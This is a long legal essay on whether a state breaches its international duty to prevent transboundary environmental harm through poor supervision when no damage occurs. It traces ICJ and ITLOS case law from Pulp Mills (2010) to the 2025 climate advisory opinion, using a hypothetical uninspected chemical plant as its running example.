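The measurement least favourable to Uruguay was taken on 9 January 2008, when chlorinated compounds in the mill's effluent reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a permitted maximum of 6. The permit allowed the company to average its results over a year, and the Court saw no convincing evidence of "a more enduring problem", so it could not find a breach.

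By eleven votes to three, the judges held that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations.

### Separate obligations, separate remedies

Argentina had tried to avoid the difficulty of proving pollution by arguing that the procedural and substantive obligations were indivisible, so that a breach of the procedural ones automatically breached the substantive ones. Uruguay thought this argument artificial and asked the Court to assess each kind of obligation separately.

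The Court sided mostly with Uruguay. In paragraph 79 it recognised "a functional link, in regard to prevention" between procedural and substantive duties, because states inform, notify and negotiate so that they can avoid damage. But a state still answers for each duty separately, according to its content. Breaching the procedural duties does not automatically breach the substantive ones. Nor does a state comply with its procedural duties merely by not polluting, and the Court said expressly that it is not excused from them.

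The separation largely determined the remedies. Argentina asked the Court to order Uruguay to cease its wrongful acts, dismantle the Orion mill, pay compensation for losses in sectors such as tourism and agriculture, and guarantee that it would not obstruct the treaty again. The Court instead declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and considered that declaration appropriate satisfaction. Uruguay had said in its last written pleading that a declaration would be enough if it lost on procedure.

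The Court declined to order cessation because the breach had ended. It found that dismantling the mill would not be an appropriate remedy, since Uruguay had been free to build it once the talks had failed and the mill's operation had breached no substantive obligation. It rejected the compensation claim because there was no substantive breach. It also declined to order guarantees of non-repetition, because it presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing a case and saw no special circumstances here.

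The result in Pulp Mills seems small after four years of litigation, but a breach without harm could still have a useful remedy. The Court refused to order cessation because the breach was in the past, not because it was merely procedural. A host state that still sends no inspectors to the chemical plant could not rely on that reason if it owes its neighbour inspections. The neighbour could then seek an order to start inspecting, which is the order that would matter most to it.

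### The dissents, and a defence of the majority

Two of the three judges who voted against the substantive finding declined to say whether Uruguay had polluted the river. Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, objected that the Court had not been equipped to decide. It had ruled on river modelling, sediment chemistry and the causes of algal blooms without appointing an expert, although its Statute allows it to do so and it had appointed three naval experts in the Corfu Channel case. Some of the scientists in Pulp Mills had appeared as counsel, so nobody could cross-examine them. The majority had also criticised that practice, but decided the case on the material it had.

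Al-Khasawneh and Simma also argued that, because substantive duties such as avoiding significant harm are so general, a state's compliance with procedure was "an essential indicator" of whether it had met them. If Uruguay had consulted Argentina in time, they wrote, the two states might have chosen a better site. Because the treaty sent disputes over planned works to the Court, they thought the judges were meant to assess risks in advance and did not have to limit themselves to measuring damage afterwards.

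The dissenters treated a missed procedural step only as evidence of a substantive breach and did not claim that it was one in itself. Their view would therefore help the plant's neighbour prove carelessness, but it would not establish that carelessness without harm is a breach. They also thought that a declaration alone undervalued the procedural breach, which is a little hard to reconcile with their vote for the paragraph that treated the declaration as appropriate satisfaction.

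Argentina's judge *ad hoc* went further in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa* (Vinuesa, 2010). Vinuesa objected to the majority's framing of the dispute in paragraph 46 of the judgment, where the Court asked whether Uruguay had complied with its substantive obligations since the Orion mill opened in November 2007. Vinuesa argued that Uruguay had breached those obligations before then by authorising both mills at a sensitive and vulnerable site. This is the clearest statement in the case that a state can breach a substantive duty before any discharge, but it is one judge's view and depends on an assessment of the site that the majority did not share.

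There is a good case for the majority's view, at least on keeping procedural and substantive obligations separate. If a failure to notify automatically counted as a failure to prevent pollution, a perfectly clean mill would be a substantive violation because a government had sent a file late, and a court might have to order its demolition. The neighbour would come close to having the veto that the treaty withheld. The separation also protects the neighbour. If the obligations were indivisible, a government in Uruguay's position could argue that it had breached nothing because the river was clean. Argentina won on the unbuilt ENCE mill because the procedural duties could be breached independently of the substantive ones.

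The majority's handling of the science is harder to defend. Several of the disputes concerned matters that a careful judge can follow, such as a Spanish word, a share of the annual phosphorus or the date on which a standard was first exceeded, but the modelling of the river's flow was not among them. Argentina had used a three-dimensional model and Botnia a two-dimensional one, and the two sides disagreed about how well the water at Fray Bentos would disperse pollutants. The Court saw "no need" to examine the models in detail because CARU "must have taken into account" the river's capacity when it set its water-quality standards. That assumption was not unreasonable, since neither government had argued otherwise, but by relying on it the Court avoided a question that an independent expert might have answered.

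Judge Cançado Trindade voted with the majority on every point and accepted the result on the evidence. But in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, Cançado Trindade (2010) criticised the Court for dwelling on chemical substances while mentioning legal principles, including prevention, only in passing. His criticism is a reason for caution about the judgment's general remarks on due diligence, which are so short that later readers have to infer a lot from them.

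### Is poor supervision a breach by itself?

In paragraph 101, the International Court of Justice said that the customary duty of prevention requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory causing significant damage to another state's environment. This wording fits either view of whether breach requires harm. The Court did not have to choose between them, because it was only explaining why Uruguay had to inform CARU.

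Paragraph 197, where the Court explained what due diligence under Article 41 involves, is more helpful to the neighbour of the chemical plant. A state must not only pass appropriate rules but also show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. The Court added that a state would be responsible if it was shown to have "failed to act diligently" and so failed to take all appropriate measures to enforce its regulations on an operator. A host state with an inspection statute but no inspectors fits this description almost exactly, and the Court did not mention harm as a further condition.

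In paragraph 204, the Court likewise said that a state has not exercised due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river or its water quality without assessing their potential effects. More generally, the Court thought that assessing such projects had become so widely accepted that it may now be a requirement of general international law wherever a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse transboundary impact. Since the assessment has to come before the project, a court can identify a failure to assess before there is anything to cause damage.

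But a failure of diligence is not always a breach. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. A lawyer for a careless state could read paragraph 204 of *Pulp Mills* the same way and argue that omitting the environmental impact assessment proves negligence, but that there is no breach until damage occurs.

The opening of paragraph 204 makes that reading hard to defend, at least for this treaty. The Court wrote that states must carry out an assessment in order "properly to comply with their obligations" under Article 41. A state that omits one has therefore not complied with Article 41, whether or not harm follows. The Court also classed Article 41 as a substantive provision. In Pulp Mills, it cited *Bosnia v. Serbia* on the burden of proof and on remedies, but not for the event-based rule in the Commission's Article 14(3).

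The way the Court assessed Uruguay's conduct gives more support to the view that a breach requires harm. The Court framed the substantive question around the period after the mill opened and spent most of its analysis on discharges and their effects. If poor supervision were enough for a breach, the judges might have asked more about what Uruguay's inspectors had done. The treaty also defines pollution as the introduction of substances "which have harmful effects", so a duty to prevent pollution could be read as a duty to prevent harm.

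In Pulp Mills, the Court relied less on harm than its framing suggests. It examined the impact assessment and the choice of site, both of which were decided years before the mill opened. It asked whether Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence over the site, and separately whether the site was unsuitable or could harm the river. It rejected Argentina's case on diligence because Botnia had evaluated four possible locations before choosing Fray Bentos. It did not dismiss the diligence question for lack of pollution.

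The Court's treatment of the discharges also suggests that a state can breach the duty without causing harm. The Court compared the discharges with the limits in Uruguay's regulations and permits, and a discharge can exceed a limit without hurting anyone. For the reading of 13 milligrams, it asked whether the excess had lasted, not whether it had damaged the river. The Court might well have found a breach if a mill had violated its permit month after month and the regulator had ignored the violations, even if the river could absorb the effluent.

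In paragraph 265, the Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay "has not acted with the requisite degree of due diligence or" that the mill's discharges had caused harm. The "or" suggests that either a lack of diligence or harm might have supported a claim. If harm were a condition of breach, the lack of conclusive evidence of harm would have been enough, and the Court would not have needed to address diligence. But one conjunction is weak evidence, particularly since proof of harm alone should not establish the breach of an obligation of conduct.

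On balance, the passages favour the view that a state can breach Article 41 by supervising badly, even if the river stays clean. The Court did not decide the point, because Argentina could not prove that Uruguay had supervised the mill carelessly, or that the mill had polluted the river. Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to Argentina, but on the evidence the Court accepted, it had regulated the mill with reasonable care. It had set conditions on the mill's permit, monitored the water before and after the mill opened, and required the company to offset its phosphorus.

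In the chemical plant example, the neighbouring state can point to a careless regulator but has no treaty provision like Article 41, which expressly requires each state to adopt rules and measures. The Court was interpreting that article when it wrote about vigilance and monitoring. Without such a treaty, the neighbour's strongest ground is the duty to assess. If the host state licensed the plant without any assessment of the risk across the border, the neighbour could complain under general international law before a leak. A complaint about the missing inspections is less certain. The Court wrote in paragraph 205 that, once a project is in operation, its environmental effects must be monitored where necessary throughout its life. But monitoring effects, for example by testing the air at the border, is different from inspecting the plant's equipment, and the Court did not say whether a state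 owes its neighbour a separate duty to carry out inspections under customary law.

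## How did courts treat the question between 2011 and 2024?

Less than a year after *Pulp Mills*, another court considered the situation in which a state supervises a private company badly but no damage follows. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) hears cases under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its Seabed Disputes Chamber deals with mining in "the Area", the treaty's name for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where a private company may mine only if a state sponsors it. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber advised on what a sponsoring state must do and when it is liable for failing to do it.

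### Liability for seabed mining

Article 139 of the Convention makes a state liable for damage caused by its failure to carry out its responsibilities. The Chamber read this as requiring a failure by the sponsoring state, damage, and a causal link between the two, and held that courts may not presume the causal link. So a sponsoring state that passes no mining law is not liable under Article 139 if the company's mining causes no damage. A state that supervised the company properly is not liable either, even if the company ruins a stretch of seabed and cannot pay for it. The Chamber suggested a trust fund for damage that nobody else has to cover.

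The Convention makes damage a condition of liability, but not of the breach itself. The obligation is therefore not event-based, meaning one that a state breaches only if the feared event occurs. The Chamber described the case without damage as one in which the sponsoring state "has failed to carry out its responsibilities". On that description, the state with no mining law has already broken its obligation, even if it is not liable under the treaty because no damage has occurred.

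The Chamber also thought that customary law covers what Article 139 leaves out. Under the customary rule, a state may be liable even if its breach causes no material damage. The Chamber called Article 139 an exception to that rule in paragraph 178 and applied the rule to sponsoring states in paragraph 210. It did not say what a state would owe for such a breach. With nothing to compensate, the state would presumably have to start supervising the company, and a court might declare that it had been in breach.

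The Chamber relied on the *Rainbow Warrior* award and the International Law Commission's commentary, which both support the cautious statement in paragraph 178. Neither quite supports the broader statement in paragraph 210 that customary law "does not make damage a requirement for the liability of States". The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal found damage to New Zealand's dignity, and the Commission said that whether damage is required depends on the primary obligation.

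The Chamber's account of due diligence is more relevant because it concerns the primary obligation. A sponsoring state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and a state that disregards those risks does not meet its obligation. The Chamber also expected the state to keep its mining laws and administrative measures in force for as long as the company's contract lasts. A court can check whether a state had such laws on a given day without knowing whether anyone damaged the seabed. A state must also supervise mineral extraction more strictly than exploration because extraction is riskier.

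All this comes from an advisory opinion on an unusually detailed treaty regime, with contracts, regulations and an international authority to administer them. There is less evidence outside such regimes. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) found little concrete state practice on preventing environmental harm in areas beyond national jurisdiction, because states have tended to address it through treaties. The Chamber's remarks on customary law are general enough to help the neighbour of the uninspected chemical plant, but they do not show that states have accepted a customary duty to inspect.

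### The road beside the San Juan River

In December 2015 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and this time one state had failed to take a precaution. The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but the right bank of its lower course is in Costa Rica. Around the end of 2010, Costa Rica began building a road there, Route 1856, without first assessing its environmental impact.

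According to the ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), the road is nearly 160 kilometres long and follows the river for 108. About half of that stretch lies within 100 metres of the bank, and parts of it are within five metres. Almost a quarter of it was to cross land that had been forest. The route also passed through a protected wetland, in a region exposed to hurricanes and earthquakes. The Court concluded that the project carried a risk of significant transboundary harm, mainly because soil could wash off the slopes into the river.

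Costa Rica replied that it had made a preliminary assessment and found no such risk, but it produced no evidence of that assessment. It also pleaded an emergency, because Nicaraguan forces had entered territory that both states claimed, and said the road would help it evacuate its land beside the San Juan. The Court was not persuaded, because the road would take years to finish and gave access to only part of that land, and Costa Rica had declared the emergency on 21 February 2011, after work had begun. Costa Rica later carried out environmental studies, one of them about three years into construction, but these measured the effects of stretches already built, and an impact assessment has to come before the project, when it can still change the design.

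The Court held unanimously that Costa Rica had breached its obligation under general international law to carry out an impact assessment. Neither the breach nor its proof required harm. The Court considered the project's size, its location and what Costa Rica had known or could have found out at the end of 2010. Unlike Uruguay in *Pulp Mills*, Costa Rica had not breached a treaty timetable. Its obligation arose simply because it was planning a risky project near another state.

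In paragraph 104 the ICJ said that before such a state starts an activity that could adversely affect another state's environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the potentially affected state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk. The Court described each of these steps as part of the state's due diligence. It also extended the duty to assess from industrial projects, the subject of *Pulp Mills*, to proposed activities in general.

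### Two per cent of the river's sediment

Nicaragua also claimed that Costa Rica had breached its substantive obligations, because soil from the road was polluting the river. Neither state disputed that some soil reached the water, but they disagreed about how much, and about whether it mattered in a river that already carried a lot of sediment.

| | Nicaragua's estimate | Costa Rica's estimate |
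|---|---|---|
| Sediment from the road each year | 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes | 75,000 tonnes |
| Total sediment in the river each year | 13,700,000 tonnes | 12,678,000 tonnes |
| Road's share | 1.4 to 1.8 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Dividing the highest sediment figure for the road by the lowest for the river gives about 2 per cent, which the Court took as the road's maximum contribution. It declined to infer significant harm from that, especially since the river's sediment varies so much naturally. It also rejected Nicaragua's argument that any measurable effect was significant. The only field measurements, which a Nicaraguan institute had taken in 2011 and 2012, showed no significant effect from the road.

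Nicaragua's more specific complaints also failed for lack of evidence. It had no direct measurements of changes in the riverbed and could not show that the road had increased its dredging. It blamed the road for "huge" deltas along the bank, but satellite images showed that at least two were older than the road. It had not identified the fish species it said the sediment had harmed. There was evidence of damage to small Costa Rican streams, but the Court would not assume the same effect in a river nearly 300 metres wide.

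In paragraph 217 the Court found that Nicaragua had not proved significant transboundary harm and that its claim of a substantive breach "must be dismissed". The Court seems to have treated harm as part of the breach. It took the same approach to a warning about future toxic spills from the road, which it called speculative and rejected because it did not "show any harm". A warning about future risk would not be expected to show present harm. A court that thought carelessness could be enough for a breach would have asked how serious the risk was and what Costa Rica was doing about it.

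One can read the judgment more narrowly. Nicaragua had mainly claimed that Costa Rica breached an obligation not to *cause* significant harm, and a state that claims to have suffered harm has to prove it. Nicaragua also alleged that the builders had ignored basic engineering principles, left piles of earth exposed to the rain and failed to put in proper drainage. The Court recorded these allegations but never decided whether Costa Rica had built the road carelessly, so it did not hold that careless construction is lawful if the river is undamaged. Still, the judgment is less helpful to the chemical plant's neighbour than *Pulp Mills*, where the Court examined Uruguay's diligence separately from the state of the river.

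The Court granted Nicaragua only a declaration that Costa Rica should have assessed the road, which it treated as appropriate satisfaction. It refused restoration and compensation because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. It also refused to order cessation, because the failure to assess did not "at present adversely affect the rights of Nicaragua" and was unlikely to do so in future. In *Pulp Mills* it had refused cessation because the breach was over. The 2015 reason is more troubling for a neighbouring state that wants a precaution taken before an accident, since the other state can always say that nothing has gone wrong yet. The neighbour would have to answer that the missing inspections affect its rights every day by exposing its people to a plant full of gas.

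In another part of the same litigation, harm mattered only to compensation. Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops on land that the Court found to be Costa Rican, which violated Costa Rica's sovereignty whether or not it damaged anything. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, points out that the Court's 2018 judgment on compensation put a money value on the lost benefits of the damaged ecosystem.

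### The risk that triggers a procedural duty

A state cannot win a procedural claim merely by showing that its neighbour did not provide an assessment or notification. In the other joined case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan without a proper transboundary impact assessment and without notifying or consulting it. The ICJ found that the dredging programme carried no risk of significant transboundary harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to assess the programme and therefore no duty to notify or consult Costa Rica.

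The Court applied the same threshold to notification in 2022, in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Chile complained that Bolivia had not notified it of several works. The Court held that, under customary law, a state on an international river must notify and consult its neighbour about planned activities that pose a risk of significant harm to that neighbour. It rejected Chile's complaint because Chile had not shown that the works posed such a risk.

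This requires only a risk of significant harm, which is easier to show than harm itself. A store of toxic gas two kilometres from a border poses such a risk even if it never leaks. But customary law protects the neighbour less than the River Uruguay treaty protected Argentina, because there is no joint commission and the state planning the project makes the first judgment about risk alone. If that state wrongly finds no risk, the neighbour may hear nothing until construction starts, and would then have to persuade a court that the risk existed.

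The date at which a court judges the risk therefore matters a good deal. For the road, the ICJ looked at the risk as it stood at the end of 2010. For the dredging, it relied partly on reports and testimony from experts whom the two states had called during the case. This later evidence mostly confirmed Nicaragua's 2006 study, which had concluded that the programme would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River, the branch that concerned Costa Rica most. The Court did not have to decide whether Nicaragua would have breached its duty if it had studied nothing and the experts had later found the dredging safe. On a strict reading of paragraph 104, that should be a breach, because Nicaragua would have skipped the first step.

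### Judges Donoghue and Dugard

Two judges in the 2015 cases addressed breach without harm more directly. *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015) starts from a customary obligation to exercise due diligence in preventing significant transboundary harm. Donoghue wrote that a lack of due diligence while a state is planning a project can engage its responsibility "even in the absence of material damage to potentially affected States". She didn't think it useful to divide the obligations into procedural and substantive ones. She also doubted that customary law contains a separate duty to assess environmental impact, and preferred to treat assessment as a requirement of due diligence.

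The judge's sentence is close to what the chemical plant's neighbour needs, but it is about planning, and the plant is already running. It is also one judge's reasoning, and she voted with the majority of thirteen to three that rejected the two states' remaining claims.

Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, reached the opposite conclusion about impact assessment. He thought it was an independent rule of customary law, with its own trigger. If the duty to assess comes only from due diligence in preventing harm, he argued, a state can skip the assessment, wait to see what happens, and say that it never had a duty of due diligence if the project proves harmless. Dugard thought that the Court itself had relied on hindsight in this way.

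Dugard was right that a court might excuse a state because no harm happened to follow, but a separate duty to assess is not the only way to prevent this. A court can also do so by judging risk objectively and as it stood at the time, as the ICJ did for the road. A separate duty still protects the neighbouring state better, because a court that misapplies due diligence must still address the missing assessment.

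### Brunnée's criticism

The international lawyer Brunnée gives the fullest criticism of how the ICJ separated procedure from substance in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*. She had always taught that assessing, notifying and consulting are duties in their own right and also part of the duty of prevention. On that view, a state that fails to assess a risky project may breach both the duty to assess and the duty of prevention, even if no harm follows. She thought the court's 2010 and 2015 judgments had obscured this overlap.

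As Brunnée reads the 2015 judgment, the ICJ now seems to distinguish a duty to take diligent steps to *prevent* harm from a duty to take diligent steps not to *cause* it. The Court treats the duty to prevent harm as a matter of procedural obligations, while a state breaches the duty not to cause harm only if significant harm occurs. She accepts that lack of care alone cannot breach a duty not to cause harm. But she objects that the duty of prevention has been reduced to a few procedural steps, although lawyers had commonly thought that a state could breach the duty of prevention itself by failing to take them.

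The road case shows that a failure to take preventive measures can fall outside both duties. The Court could find a breach when Costa Rica omitted the impact assessment because an assessment is a procedural step. Drainage isn't a procedural step, so bad drainage could matter only as a cause of harm. Yet building a road beside a river without proper drainage is a failure to take preventive measures in the most ordinary sense, and the Court never ruled on it. The chemical plant's inspections are more like drainage than like an impact assessment. If these two duties were the only ones, nobody could complain of the missing inspections until the gas escaped.

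Brunnée also thought it odd that the Court, having found that Costa Rica had failed to assess the road, said it did not need to examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua. She thought the Court most likely saw the duties as a sequence, in which a state has to notify only after an assessment has confirmed the risk. On that reading, a state that never makes an assessment breaches the duty to assess, as Costa Rica did, but commits no further breach by keeping its neighbour uninformed.

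Her criticism supports a harsher one that she does not make. The ICJ dismissed the claim of breach because Nicaragua had not proved harm, treating proof of harm as the test of breach. This is a mistake for an obligation of conduct, because a state can cause harm despite taking due care and can fail to take due care without causing harm. McIntyre similarly says the duty concerns the conduct of the state where harm originates, not the resulting harm, and finds the guidance in the two judgments "not entirely consistent".

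### Harm as evidence of carelessness

A defender of the ICJ could reply that harm is often the only reliable evidence that a state took too little care. Due diligence is a vague standard, and the judges who apply it are not engineers. The affected state usually can't enter the other state's territory to collect evidence. Costa Rica objected that Nicaragua's experts had overestimated the eroding areas, which they could not measure directly because the road was on Costa Rican soil. It also pointed out, fairly, that Nicaragua could have taken samples from its own river. A neighbour may be able to measure a project's effects only on its own side of the border, and those effects give the court firmer evidence than a dispute between experts about good practice.

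This is a good argument for treating harm as evidence of a breach, but not for making it part of the breach. If harm matters only because it helps to prove carelessness, a state should be able to prove carelessness in other ways, such as through construction records, inspection reports or a missing law. The ICJ did not need sediment figures to find that Costa Rica had failed to assess the road, and the regulator's empty file on the chemical plant would be equally clear evidence of carelessness.

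The sediment figures were poor evidence of care because they depended on both how much soil the builders let into the river and how much it already carried. The same road, built with the same care beside a clear mountain stream, might have caused obvious and serious damage. A muddy river arguably needs less protection, and so less care, but the Court would have had to examine the building work to apply that lower standard.

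For rare accidents, the absence of harm is weaker evidence still. Suppose that a well-inspected plant has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, a neglected plant has a 1 per cent chance, and an outsider initially thinks a given plant is equally likely to be either. Ten years without a leak should lower the outsider's estimate that the plant is neglected only from 50 per cent to about 48. A leak in that time should raise it to about 91 per cent. So the defender of the ICJ is right that an accident can reveal a good deal about the care that came before it. But a court that treats ten years without an accident as a defence is mostly rewarding luck, because those years reveal almost nothing about the care taken.

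McIntyre observes that formal findings of responsibility are rare in disputes over shared rivers, even though the effects of harm there tend to be immediate and the responsible state is relatively easy to identify. He attributes this largely to uncertainty about what the rules require. Whether or not damage has occurred, a court has to settle what reasonable care was before it can find a breach.

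The reply is strongest where the standard is vague and the state has taken some action. If the host state inspects the plant every three years and the neighbour thinks it should do so every year, a court may well require evidence of a leak, or at least a near miss, before finding the schedule unreasonable. A court doesn't need that evidence to find a state's conduct unreasonable if the state has done nothing at all.

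### The climate opinion of the law of the sea tribunal

In May 2024 the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea returned to due diligence in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by a group of small island states. It advised that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are pollution of the marine environment under the Convention, and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control that pollution. This is an obligation of conduct, but the Tribunal called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea.

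The Tribunal built on the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 statement about plausible indications of risk. A state does not meet its obligation if it disregards or does not adequately account for the risks of activities under its jurisdiction or control, even where the science is incomplete. The Tribunal added that a state which fails to comply engages its international responsibility. It did not require prior proof that the state's own emissions had harmed a particular country. Under this opinion, the likelihood of harm helps determine how much care a state owes, and the state breaches its duty by taking less care than that.

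The Convention's wording made this easier. It defines pollution to include substances that are *likely* to have harmful effects, so a state can fail to control pollution before any harm occurs. The River Uruguay treaty instead refers to substances that have such effects. The Tribunal was also advising on a problem that had already begun to damage the sea, so it did not have to consider a state that had neglected a danger that never caused harm, like the host state whose chemical plant has not leaked. And because the Tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the sea, its opinion leaves open whether the customary duty of prevention works the same way on land.

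## What did the 2025 climate opinion change?

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice came much closer to saying that a careless state is in breach before any harm occurs. It did so in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion on what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions. The Court wrote in paragraph 409 that a state which does not exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment "commits an internationally wrongful act", and it did not add that harm must follow. The 2015 road judgment has no statement as direct, and the closest passage in *Pulp Mills* concerned a treaty.

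If that sentence means what it appears to mean, the host state of the uninspected chemical plant is already in breach. That reading is open to doubt because the Court was advising on a problem that has already done a lot of damage, and in paragraph 429 it described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm".

Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, traces the opinion to a campaign started by law students and led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. On 29 March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the Court two questions. Question (a) was what obligations states have to protect the climate system from emissions. Question (b) was what legal consequences follow for states that "have caused significant harm" to it. Because question (b) was limited to states that had caused harm, a literal answer might not have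 helped the plant's neighbour before any harm occurred.

The ICJ treated question (b) as a question about breach. In paragraph 105 it explained that legal consequences follow from a wrongful act, so it would set out the consequences for states that had breached the obligations it identified under question (a). It declined to advise on harm that a state causes lawfully.

### When the duty begins

The ICJ found that the customary duty of prevention covers climate change, a global process to which every state contributes. Some participants in the proceedings had argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another. In paragraph 274 the court said that the duty arises from a risk of significant harm to the environment. States owe it where "no harm has yet been caused" but such a risk exists, and also where some harm has happened and more may follow.

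In paragraph 275, the Court considered the probability and magnitude of harm together, as the International Law Commission did in 2001, and required more care as either increases. Suppose one plant has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand people, and another has a one in ten chance of killing a hundred. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. The Court gave no formula, so it did not say that the two plants need equal care, but a state could not ignore the first plant just because an accident there is unlikely. Under paragraph 300, as under the Commission's articles, the existence of a risk is an objective matter.

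The 2025 opinion settles when the duty begins, but not when a state breaches it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the duty to prevent genocide also began once there was a serious danger, but the Court held that a state could breach it only if genocide occurred. In its 2025 account of the duty of prevention, the ICJ twice quoted paragraph 430 of that judgment, on the effort a state must make, but never paragraph 431, on the need for genocide to occur. The omission supports a neighbouring state's argument that a breach can precede harm, but the Court did not rule on that question.

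The Court oddly cited paragraph 217 of the 2015 road judgment for the proposition that the duty requires a risk of harm. In that paragraph, it had dismissed Nicaragua's claim because Nicaragua had not proved *harm*. The judges may now read the paragraph as being about risk, or they may only have been collecting earlier references to significant harm. They did not say they were departing from the 2015 judgment, so a lawyer for a careless state can still rely on it.

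### What due diligence requires

The ICJ drew on the law of the sea tribunal's 2024 opinion when it said in paragraph 281 that a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. It added that, for climate change, effective monitoring must accompany the rules. The host state in the example has little beyond a statute.

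Due diligence also requires a state to actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge a risk, so a regulator that has never visited the plant can't excuse itself by saying nobody told it about a corroded valve. A poor state that lacks the capacity to obtain or act on this information may have an excuse, but the Court warned in paragraph 292 that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

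In paragraph 289 of the 2025 opinion, the ICJ divided the duty of prevention into substantive elements, such as taking appropriate measures, and procedural elements, such as notifying and consulting. States exercise due diligence through both. The 2015 judgment had left the bad drainage on Costa Rica's road outside both the procedural duties and the duty not to cause harm. Under the 2025 division, drainage and inspections at a chemical plant both fall under the substantive elements because they are measures to prevent harm.

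The Court called procedural and substantive duties distinct in paragraph 295, and repeated from *Pulp Mills* that states answer for them separately. Late notification does not necessarily mean that a state has failed to control the danger, but a state that does nothing to control it can now be in breach on that ground alone, even if it notifies its neighbour promptly.

The Court also treated environmental impact assessment as one part of a broader duty on states to assess environmental risks. This may help the neighbour, because the plant is already running, whereas the older cases concerned proposed projects. The Court did not say how often a state must repeat an assessment.

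The ICJ's 2025 opinion made it easier for climate claimants to prove carelessness when no harm has occurred, which is usually difficult. The court said that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state substantially meets its customary duties. A state outside the treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has "the full burden" of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. In a climate case, a court could compare a state's policies with what other states have agreed to do, whereas Argentina had to prove its case in *Pulp Mills* with samples from the river. A commentary from Columbia Law School similarly concludes that the opinion's specific criteria make it easier to assess whether a state has breached its duty.

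The chemical plant's neighbour has no such treaty to cite. It could cite industry codes and inspection guidelines instead, because the Court accepted that non-binding standards can help determine what due diligence requires.

### The regulator's failure and the company's emissions

In paragraph 428, the ICJ said that a state is responsible for its own failure to exercise "regulatory due diligence", for example when it does not pass the laws needed to limit private emissions. The court was responding to some participants' objection that states are not responsible for the emissions of private companies, and it said that this problem therefore does not arise. Foster calls the obligation to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion.

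The principle was not new, and the Court cited *Pulp Mills* and the Tehran embassy case for it. But the Court also said, in paragraph 427, that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its obligations to protect the climate system, not the emission of greenhouse gases. In the border example, the host state's wrong would likewise be its failure to inspect, not the company's leak. If so, there seems to be little reason to make the neighbour wait for a leak before it can complain.

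### Responsibility without harm

In paragraph 433 the ICJ said that causing damage is not a requirement for responsibility "as such". It named only two conditions, attribution and a wrongful act, which apply "whether the act causes harm or not". An injured state must prove causation only when it claims reparation.

Taken alone, paragraph 433 only restates Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which is consistent with a primary rule that requires harm. If the duty of prevention is event-based, no wrongful act occurs until gas crosses the border, so paragraph 433 has nothing to apply to before then. The host state could accept the whole paragraph and still deny that it is in breach.

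The host state's lawyer could also point out that the Court said only that the act need not *cause* harm, which leaves open whether harm must *occur*. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, genocide had to occur for Serbia to be in breach, but Serbia's inaction did not have to have caused it. Climate change fits that pattern rather well, because the Court accepted that emissions are already causing significant harm and that it may be difficult to work out how much of it one state's breach has caused. On this reading, every state that is careless about emissions is in breach because the feared harm has occurred, but the host state is not, because its plant has not leaked.

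That argument is consistent with paragraph 433, but hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. In paragraph 445 the ICJ said that the duties to cease a wrongful act and not to repeat it "apply irrespective of the existence of harm". A state can cease a wrongful act only if it is committing one, so the Court must have thought that there can be a wrongful act without harm. The host state's lawyer could answer that the Court was referring to other obligations, such as the Paris Agreement's requirement that each state submit a national climate plan. A state that submits no plan breaches that requirement whatever happens to the climate.

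Paragraph 409 is harder to dismiss because it concerns the duty of prevention itself. The Court said there that a state incurs responsibility by failing to take all the measures within its power, not merely because the desired result is not achieved. In paragraph 444, the Court's examples of wrongful acts include a state's failure to regulate emissions under its duty of due diligence and its failure to carry out impact assessments.

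Even paragraph 409 leaves the host state an argument that harm must occur before there is a breach. Its wording closely follows paragraph 430 of *Bosnia v. Serbia*, and in the next paragraph of that judgment the Court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. But in 2025 the Court added no such condition before concluding that a state that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act. It also dropped the word "manifestly", which the 2007 judgment had used to describe the failure that makes a state responsible. On the duty of prevention, paragraph 409 is the neighbour's best authority, and paragraph 433 mostly supports it.

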